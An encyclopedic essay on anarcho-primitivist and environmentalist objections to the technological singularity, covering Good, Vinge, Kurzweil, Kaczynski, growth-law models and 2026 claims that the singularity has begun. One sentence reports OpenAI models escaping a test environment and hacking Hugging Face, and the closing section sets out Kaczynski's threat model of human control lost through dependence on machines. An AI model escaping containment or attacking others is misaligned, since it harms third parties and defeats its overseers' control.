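# Anarcho-Primitivist and Environmentalist Objections to the Technological Singularity

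## What the singularity is and who objects to it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, usually driven by superhuman AI, becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and physicists use "singularity" for a point where a function or theory breaks down, such as the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technology in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

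Some technologists look forward to this event, and some think nobody could prevent it. Their opponents include anarchists who reject civilisation altogether, critics of industrial technology, and environmentalists of several kinds. These opponents argue that a singularity would take away what autonomy people have left, and that the growth leading up to it would exceed ecological limits and overrun wild nature. Most of them add that people can still refuse it.

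### Three versions of the idea

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the earliest careful version of the argument in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

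Good's argument takes for granted that the gains from each generation of machines to the next will not shrink. If each gain is *r* times the one before it, and *r* is less than 1, the gains add up to a finite total. With *r* at one half, for example, all the later generations together add only as much as the first did. The total grows without limit only if *r* stays at 1 or above. For the growth to be sudden, each generation must also take less time than the last.

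Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that shortening of time part of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

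Vinge cared most about the break in predictability. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a greater intelligence would be to us roughly what we are to animals, so human forecasts would stop working. Science-fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, very powerful computers would exist but never wake up, and hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work.

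The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's version reached the widest public. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he took up Vinge's word and, as *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) puts it, "added a twist": people would go beyond their biological bodies and brains by merging with computers, through nanotechnology and brain–computer interfaces. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, dates he repeated in 2024. He estimated in 2005 that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He bases his dates on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so grows at least exponentially.

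These versions do not fit together well, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. Kurzweil predicts the future by extending a curve through 2045, which Vinge thought nobody could do. Good's version also requires a sudden jump once machines take over design, while Kurzweil's does not. A good argument against one version may therefore not apply to another. Evidence that limits on energy or materials will slow the growth is a serious problem for Kurzweil's dates but a smaller one for Good, whose argument requires only a machine that is good enough at design. Fear of losing control applies most directly to Good's and Vinge's machines, because Kurzweil can answer that people will be part of whatever escapes control.

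### A goal and a forecast

Proponents often conflate the claim that the singularity is a worthy goal with the claim that it will happen whatever anyone wants, though the two have little logical connection.

Good later gave up the goal of building an ultra-intelligent machine but still expected one. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on people building such a machine soon, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. In a 1998 autobiographical note written in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

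Vinge thought the period after the singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities and not necessarily the most frightening one. Yet he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought people might at most set the initial conditions, and admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might be hard to identify.

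An objector who wants people to refuse the singularity therefore has to prove both that it would be a disaster and that people could prevent it. If Vinge was right that competition makes it unavoidable, proving only the first gives people no practical advice. Proponents also have to do more than show that the singularity is coming, because that alone gives no one a reason to welcome it.

### Announcements that it has begun

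Since 2025 some of the people who build AI have also claimed that the singularity is already under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described the use of AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, just as his AI company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round (LaPresse, 2026).

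Altman went further in July. He said "We're now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting. In the text, which he printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quotes Vinge and declares that "the singularity is here". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has been a little more cautious and speaks of standing in its "foothills". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects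 say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

They probably don't all mean the same thing. Clark means that AI is speeding up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. His evidence is that AI systems have supplied core insights in open mathematical problems, and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Kahn adds that in October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical papers on more than 370 open problems. The Collisons were looking at commerce, where new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year.

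None of this shows that Good's loop has closed. Axios reported that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers, and that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. Altman's podcast remarks came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an expert's view that the breach did not prove Altman right.

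Altman's essay makes the announcement harder to test because it describes one smooth exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If that is true at every point, no point is the singularity, and 2026 is no better a candidate than 2016 or 2036. Vinge, by contrast, predicted a break. Still, the acceleration is real, so objectors who were arguing against a forecast twenty years ago now have to explain how anyone would stop work that is well advanced and profitable.

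### The objectors

The most radical objectors are the anarcho-primitivists, who trace domination to civilisation itself, including agriculture and the division of labour, and favour a return to non-civilised life. Their best-known writer is the American John Zerzan. In a 2014 Gizmodo interview, *Why Do the Anarcho-Primitivists Want to Abolish Civilization?*, he distinguishes tools from technology by how much specialisation they require. He associates tools that users can make and control themselves with equality and flexibility, and systems that depend on experts with distance and rigidity. Zerzan argues that the domestication of plants and animals began a logic of control that has deepened ever since and now extends to nanotechnology and the "very unhealthy fantasies of transhumanist neuroscience and AI".

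When Zerzan writes about the future, he usually criticises transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. He says less about an intelligence explosion. In *As technology swamps our lives, the next Unabombers are waiting*, the journalist Jamie Bartlett asked him whether violent anti-technology groups would emerge as the singularity approached. Zerzan, who does not condone violence, thought they might. Other anarchists have since written about AI directly. *Generative AI Isn't Your Friend* (ziq, 2026) rejects the common left-wing position that the problem is capitalism and not AI, and argues for dismantling the data centres instead of putting them under workers' control.

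Neo-Luddism is a looser family of movements that oppose many modern technologies for their social or ecological effects. The name honours the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Chellis Glendinning, an American psychologist, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990. She denied that neo-Luddites oppose technology as such, but proposed dismantling many technologies, including nuclear power, genetic engineering, television and computers. In *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), Kirkpatrick Sale told the history of the original Luddites and drew lessons from it for the computer age. Glendinning's manifesto predates Vinge's essay, and Sale was writing about the computers and factories of his own time, so applying their arguments to the singularity means extending them.

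Theodore Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley until 1969 and then moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray and injured 23 other people. In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. His brother recognised the ideas and the style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in 1996. He died in prison in 2023, serving a life sentence.

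Kaczynski opposes the technological system, by which he means modern technology and the organisations that run it, which he regards as one interdependent whole. In a 2008 essay, he rejected anarcho-primitivism's picture of primitive life as easy, gentle and equal, though many readers class him with the primitivists. Zerzan had become his confidant during the criminal case, supporting his ideas but condemning the bombings. Zerzan criticised the essay, according to the online biography *John Zerzan*, and by 2014 the two were no longer on friendly terms.

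Kaczynski also engages with the singularity more directly than the other objectors do. *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) discusses Kurzweil by name and compares the technologists' hopes to the beliefs of apocalyptic cults. Kurzweil had quoted the manifesto at length in 1999, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared being Kaczynski's next target, began showing friends the passage before telling them who wrote it. A publisher's note in Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* reprints Joy's verdict that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". Joy was right, because Kaczynski's murders condemn him but do not answer his premises.

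Environmentalists mostly address the singularity indirectly. Deep ecology, which the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss named in 1973, holds that non-human life has value apart from its use to people. The platform that Næss and George Sessions drew up in 1984, nine years before Vinge's essay, does not mention machine intelligence. Deep ecology still bears on the singularity because its supporters would not accept the justification needed for turning ever more of the Earth into energy and computing equipment. Advocates of degrowth, such as Giorgos Kallis and Jason Hickel, want a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich economies to bring them within ecological limits. They seldom discuss the singularity, but if they are right about the limits, the economic expansion that Kurzweil and Altman count on cannot continue for long.

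A larger and more moderate group opposes particular technologies and keeps the rest. In *Enough* (2003), for example, the American environmentalist Bill McKibben accepts most of modern life but argues against the genetic redesign of children, advanced nanotechnology and machines that outstrip people. He names and answers the technologists who promote them. These critics do not have to defend hunting and gathering or explain how eight billion people would eat without industry, but they do have to explain why they accept some technologies and reject others.

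### The proponents who answer them

Kurzweil is the main defender of the singularity as both a goal and a forecast. Max More, the philosopher who gave transhumanism its modern definition in 1990, shares the goal but doubts the forecast. He expects a surge of progress rather than one sudden break.

Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer who ran for US president in 2016, debated the primitivist Zerzan at Stanford University in November 2014. Shortly before the debate, Istvan wrote in a column for *Motherboard* that he agreed with the primitivists' main point, that technology is changing the human being for the worse for anyone who wants to remain human, which transhumanists do not. He also described a village in Vanuatu, which he first visited in 1995, where people told him that little more than half of the children lived to adulthood.

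Fifth Estate's *Transhumanism vs. Primitivism* (2015), written by an anarchist in the debate's audience who admired Zerzan's work, reports that Istvan first claimed technology was better for happiness, later conceded happiness and community to the primitivists, and then dismissed happiness as "just a bunch of neurons firing". If the report is fair, this was a large concession, because a defender of the singularity who gives up on happiness has to argue from longer life and greater powers, and must then explain why those are worth having.

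Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued with Sale in the magazine in 1995 and has defended technology against its critics ever since, but he is not a typical believer in the singularity. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports Kelly's view that a singularity is visible only in retrospect, as the invention of language was, and that the AI singularity will therefore always seem about to happen. Kelly calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow and uneven improvement that creates new problems.

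Anarchists disagree about advanced technology. Anarcho-transhumanists such as William Gillis share Zerzan's hostility to the state and to hierarchy, but they favor advanced technology. To them, freedom means having more options, including options over one's own body, and a world without such technology would offer fewer. Unlike Istvan's criticism, theirs is awkward for primitivists because it starts from the primitivists' own commitment to freedom.

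## Whether the singularity is inevitable

Vinge expected competition to bring about the singularity if it was possible at all. Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from measurements of how fast technology has improved. He forecasts that the improvement will keep accelerating, and he tends to assume that nobody can stop it. The assumption does not follow from the forecast, and different objectors dispute each.

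### Kurzweil's argument from trends

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that evolution speeds up through feedback, because each stage produces better methods that people or organisms use to produce the next. He regards technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution: the first cells took billions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took a few years. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds a second source of growth.

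Ray Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil accepts that each computing technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as engineers exhaust its possibilities. But each time, a new technology continued the growth. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

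A quarter of a century ago, Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing power per dollar would keep growing, but he overestimated how much that growth would accelerate. He forecast that by about 2023 $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Graphics cards at about that price in 2023 delivered less than a tenth of it, even when using their least precise arithmetic. That shortfall delays an exponential forecast by only a few doublings, but it is evidence against his claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

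### Three growth laws

Kurzweil backs his charts with some short algebra. Call the stock of knowledge about building computers *W*. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows in proportion to that power. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀eᵏᵗ

This is exponential growth. Under a hyperbolic law, knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, as it might if every discovery made all researchers better at finding the next one:

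dW/dt = kW², so W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t)

The bottom of that fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(kW₀), and *W* becomes infinite on a definite date. The logistic law, which produces the S-curve, has a ceiling *M*, and growth slows as *W* approaches it:

dW/dt = kW(1 − W/M)

Suppose that *W* starts at 1, that *k* is 0.05 (about 5% a year) and that the logistic ceiling is 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
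| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.104 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20.0 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2.67 |
| 100 | 148 | no finite value | 60 |

In year 2 the three curves differ by less than 1%, and nobody measures technological progress that precisely. The hyperbola can be distinguished fairly soon, because its growth rate has doubled by the time *W* has doubled. The logistic curve's ceiling takes much longer to detect. After twenty years its growth rate has fallen only from 4.95% to 4.87%, a change that the ordinary fluctuations of any real series would hide. Yet by year 100 the exponential is well over twice as high as the logistic curve.

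Kurzweil's own singularity is not the infinite kind. He writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the break exists only from the viewpoint of people who cannot keep up. He does add that spending on computers grows exponentially too, which changes his equation to dW/dt = keᶜᵗW. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but it is still finite at every date. (The formula he prints rises only as the exponential of *t*², so he understated his own result.)

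In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) questions Kurzweil's assumption that spending on computers follows a fixed schedule. If knowledge makes the economy richer and a richer economy buys more computers, the feedback is stronger than Kurzweil assumes, and his equation reaches infinity in finite time. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify such strong feedback on theoretical grounds.

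Good's intelligence explosion fits the hyperbolic pattern better, because in it machines do the research. Sandberg describes a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which machines of roughly human ability join the community of computer scientists and shorten the doubling time of computing power. The equation reaches infinity in under five years with spending set at 1 in the model's units, and in about 21 years with a hundredth of that, so even a drastic cut in spending only delays the singularity in this model.

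Such infinities usually mark the point where a model stops applying. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit their data well, but population stopped following it around 1970 and was about 8.3 billion on the predicted date.

### S-curves and diminishing returns

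Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, has argued with Kurzweil over these curves for two decades. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Modis's early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, so they disagree about largely the same data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) maintains that natural growth is never exponential for long. He argues that Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves does not avoid this limit, because the whole cascade sits within a larger S-curve that also levels off.

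Modis also tries to estimate how much growth is left. When an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, a gap most people can see. The ceiling is then seven to eight times the current level. He adds a rule of thumb that nothing seriously affects society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size, citing American oil production, Moore's law and world population as support. A technology that is already transforming society could therefore grow at most about another fourteenfold, far too little for a singularity.

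The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. If a curve shows no visible bend, its ceiling is more than about seven times today's level, and it could be a million times today's level. The upper bound depends entirely on the rule of thumb, and one of the rule's three cases is circular, because Modis required his curve for Moore's law to level off by the late 2020s.

Modis also thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. By 2022, about two thirds of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication Union, as were more than nine in ten Americans. Modis had allowed that Africa, China and India would catch up eventually, but he mistook a pause in growth for a ceiling.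 Forecasters who use S-curves can make that mistake as easily as Kurzweil can mistake a period of steep growth for endless exponential growth.

Modis's other argument uses lists of historical turning points. He treats the major ones as equally important and defines importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next event, so turning points that are closer together must each add more complexity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) wrote that the exponential trend implied five new turning points by then, that none had occurred, and that the next was due around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Modis (2025) counts AI as a turning point, dated to 2023, and fits a bell-shaped curve to 14 events since the domestication of fire. The curve peaks about now, and he expects the next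 event around 2050–2052.

By Modis's own earlier reckoning, AI arrived ten years early. His new curve is also weakest at AI, the point that matters most, because nobody can calculate how much complexity AI added until the next turning point comes. The lists of events are weak evidence too, since Modis and a colleague drew up 25 of the 128 events and ChatGPT supplied another 25, which Modis checked. Sandberg warns that people remember recent events better, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick the ones that suit a theory. His warning applies equally to Kurzweil, who replotted Modis's original list and found that the rate of major change doubles every decade.

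The archaeologist Joseph Tainter's objection rests on diminishing returns, and it applies even if technology has no upper limit. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists and infrastructure, and that each addition tends to achieve less than the last. He included scientific research among his examples. In 2010 he, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo reported that American inventors had been producing fewer patents per head since the 1970s, while the teams behind each patent grew.

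In the notation above, Tainter's claim means that *W* grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself smaller than 1. If the power is one half, *W* reaches 2.25 in year 20, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth. In year 100 it reaches about 12, compared with 148. Sandberg reports a harsher rule proposed by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the money spent. Under this rule, spending on science has to grow exponentially to keep discoveries coming at a steady rate.

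### The evidence of 2026

AI's progress in mathematics has sped up, when it should be slowing by now if AI were near the top of its S-curve. When the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checks such proofs, confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

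Rescher's rule does not seem to describe such a year well. But benchmark scores cannot be used to determine which growth law AI is following. No score can pass 100%, so every benchmark produces an S-curve, with a ceiling that its designers chose.

The same caution applies to the figure most directly relevant to Good's feedback loop. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from ratings by its own models that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the share had kept growing exponentially at that pace, it would have passed 100% in November, so its growth had to slow whatever happened to AI. The loop depends on research as a whole getting faster. If the other 74% of the work takes as long as before and cannot be done at the same time as Claude's share,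 doing Claude's share instantly would make the whole process only about a third faster.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and the "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

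This is strong evidence that AI was not about to level off in early 2025. It is weaker evidence for a law, since 18 months is a short stretch of any curve and forecasters can also underestimate logistic growth. Tainter's objection also holds up better than Modis's, because it concerns the cost of each advance. AI companies have increased spending very quickly to get these results, and if progress depends on such growth, it will slow when investors or the electricity supply can no longer support it. But AI may also lower the cost of research, because a company can copy a trained model, whereas a society has to train each new human researcher for decades.

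### Whether anyone could stop it

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil's proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". No trend could prove that, because Kurzweil's curves record what engineers, firms and governments did while they wanted better computers and could pay for them. The curves are little evidence of what would happen if enough of them stopped wanting that. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, who considered Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thinks the trend has a deeper cause. But if Isaac was even partly right, the curve was smooth because companies were working to the same schedule, which people could change.

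Societies have slowed rapid growth before. Modis gives deaths in car accidents as an example, and suggests that the environmentalists who fought nuclear power in the 1980s may have been reacting to how fast it was growing. The nuclear case helps objectors, although rising costs also held nuclear power back.

Kurzweil makes a narrower claim when critics press him. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) denies that "any particular story is inevitable" and says only that evolution will keep up its exponential pace. Yet in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he had called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization" and said that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for companies and nations. The economic argument matters more. It is about rivalry, much like Vinge's, and does not depend on exponential trends. Kurzweil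 adds that bans drive research underground.

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul set out a theory of uncontrollable technology. He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. Ellul argued that when people select methods for efficiency, they don't really choose, because the best method displaces the others. He proposed two laws, that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it tends to grow geometrically because each technique makes others possible. The second is very close to the law of accelerating returns, which appeared nearly half a century later, although Ellul dreaded the growth he described. He did not think the outcome was inevitable. In a foreword to the American edition, he allowed that people might change course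 if enough of them understood the danger, though he gave little reason to expect it.

Kaczynski admired Ellul but took a harder line. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, a part of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2016) says that a society's development can never be subject to rational control. He ridicules Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, for hoping to "shape the advances" of technology for the common good. He thinks that competition between organisations will defeat any such plan.

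He disputes little of Kurzweil's technical case. In his notes he grants that there is evidence for the ever-accelerating power of computers, and he has "little doubt" that machines with more than human general intelligence are feasible, given enough time and resources. He does doubt Kurzweil's dates, and whether the most powerful organisations will ever need such machines. He does not consider the singularity inevitable, because he expects the technological system to collapse first, but he does think it inevitable that nobody will steer the system while it lasts.

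Kurzweil quotes a passage in which Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a unified system, so people cannot keep modern medicine, for example, and discard the industries behind it. Kurzweil agrees that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but says he and Kaczynski disagree about which is larger. Because nobody can pick out the good parts, Kaczynski wants to bring down the whole system and Kurzweil wants to keep nearly all of it. Kurzweil would allow narrow prohibitions, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, so he believes in more control than Kaczynski does. But both see technology as a single process with its own direction, which people must mostly accept or reject as a whole.

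Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, rejects that picture. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) also expects huge and sudden changes, but writes that "whatever happens will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He calls treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, people borrow money they do not need because a crude credit-scoring program will then rate them well, and so "we make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart". People adapt to the program because banks have chosen to trust it, not because anything in the program forces them to.

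In the same essay, Lanier predicted that software would stay too brittle for computers to become "superintelligent, virtuoso engineers". That prediction looks poor now that AI writes much of the code at the companies that build it. His point about responsibility does not depend on it, and he was still making that point in an April 2026 lecture, where he complained that people talk about AI as "a thing" that does this or that, according to Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026).

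James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025) explains who benefits from the prediction that superintelligence is inevitable. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities in Cork, describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives announce that human-level AI is coming whether anyone likes it or not. Investors then fund it, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions, while other kinds of AI lack resources. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". He accepts that some technological change is certain but regards its direction as a political choice.

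O'Sullivan also treated superintelligence as speculation, something people had predicted was two decades away since the middle of the twentieth century. That part of his case is much weaker after the events of 2026. The political part is still sound, but it proves less than he suggests. A self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true, and a government that rejects it still has to decide what to do about rivals who believe it.

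Lanier's view has a similar gap, because people can be fully responsible for what they do and still be unable to change the result individually. Drivers in a traffic jam, for example, all chose to set out, but no single driver can clear the road. Kaczynski could therefore accept that individuals make every decision and still say that the system will replace anyone who refuses. To answer him, Lanier and O'Sullivan would have to show that enough people can refuse together. They have at least shown that this is a political question that trends in computing power can't settle.

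### The comparison with religion

Many critics think believers in the singularity have adopted a religion without noticing. Kaczynski calls it "Technianity". In his account, the singularity corresponds to Judgment Day, or to the Revolution in Marxism, and the utopia after it to the Kingdom of God. The technologists are the Elect, and they expect eternal life. He observes that such cults tend to appear in times of upheaval, and suspects the believers are escaping their own anxiety about where technological society is heading.

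Writers with no sympathy for Kaczynski's politics have made the same comparison. The science journalist John Horgan, in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and argued that neuroscientists understood far too little about the brain for anyone to copy one. The philosopher John Gray argued in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern utopian movements adopted the Christian story of history moving towards a final deliverance. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he placed Kurzweil in the tradition of Victorian spiritualists and Bolshevik "God-builders" who hoped that science would defeat death. Gray disagrees with Lanier about control, however, having written in *Straw Dogs* (2002) that humankind cannot control technology.

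In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his 2010 book, Lanier compares the singularity with the Rapture, when some American evangelicals believe God will soon carry the faithful up to heaven. He worries that someone who expects either event soon has less reason to fix the problems of this life, and that an engineer may stop designing technology to serve people. In a conversation on the website Edge, he compared people who contribute their work to AI, such as the translators whose texts the systems draw on, with the builders of the pyramids. In his comparison, both groups are told that they are serving a deity, while an elite collects the benefit.

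Kurzweil replies that he reached his view through data. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that as an inventor he noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began tracking technological trends to time his own. He says he was never looking for a substitute for ordinary faith. Kaczynski answers that St Paul was not looking for one either, and was persecuting Christians right up to his conversion. That is a good reply to Kurzweil's remark about his motives, but it does not address his data. Kurzweil has sometimes weakened his own case, as when he described evolution in his reply to Lanier as moving "in a spiritual direction", towards the unlimited intelligence, beauty and love that people have attributed to God.

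The primitivists are open to the same charge. Gillis, in *15 Post-Primitivist Theses*, writes that the movement framed the turn to farming and mass society as the "Fall from Eden". Its last judgment is the permanent crash of civilisation, which many primitivists consider certain. It even has a saved remnant, the radicals whom Gillis mocks for collecting survival skills as if they were tokens for a comfortable bungalow after the collapse. He also complains that treating the crash as inevitable has made people lose their sense that they need to act, and Lanier makes a very similar complaint about the singularity. Only half of the charge applies to Kaczynski, who rejected the idyllic picture of primitive life but is as sure of the collapse as Kurzweil is that the singularity will arrive in 2045.

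These resemblances don't show whether either forecast is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea, partly because it sounded like Genesis. Most physicists accepted it after two radio astronomers found the leftover radiation in the 1960s, and by then Lemaître's religion was irrelevant. An astronomer's warning of an approaching asteroid would also resemble a prophecy of judgment day, but people would be foolish to ignore the measurements for that reason.

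When a believer hopes a prediction will come true, others have reason to check how the believer chose the evidence. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit his curves, and Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. He is right about the price of computing, which anyone can check by comparing machines. His chart of historical turning points is much less reliable, because someone had to choose which events to include. He has no series of measurements to support his claim that people will be able to live as long as they want. Kaczynski noticed this gap, writing that there is evidence about what computers will be able to do but none that society will use them to keep anyone alive for centuries.

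## How growing dependence could end human control

Kaczynski already took the prospect of superhuman machines seriously in 1995. Paragraphs 172 to 174 of his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which he signed "FC", describe how human control over such machines could be lost without people surrendering it or machines seizing it.

### The argument in the manifesto

Kaczynski starts by assuming that computer scientists will build machines that do everything better than people can. Large organised systems of machines would then do all the work, and people would either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them.

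In the first case, he thinks nobody can guess how the machines would behave, so humanity would be at their mercy. Readers may object that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all their power. Kaczynski replies that they could drift into the same position without ever choosing it:

1. Society and its problems become more complex, while machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of their decisions, "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones".
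3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
5. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide, which puts the machines in effective control.

In this scenario, everyone who delegates a decision to a machine gets a better result, so no one makes an obvious mistake. The argument also does not depend on machines seeking power, so proof that an AI would not seek it would not refute the argument.

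Dependence alone would not end human control. A city cannot survive without its water supply, but the council still runs the waterworks. People can control a system they dare not switch off if they can tell when it is working badly, so Kaczynski's argument also needs its third step. That step is open to doubt because people can often judge work they cannot do themselves, as patients do when they compare surgeons' survival rates. The second step assumes this ability, since people delegate after seeing better results. Kaczynski therefore has to add that they later lose it. They might, if nobody still made such decisions unaided, because there would then be nothing to compare the machines with.

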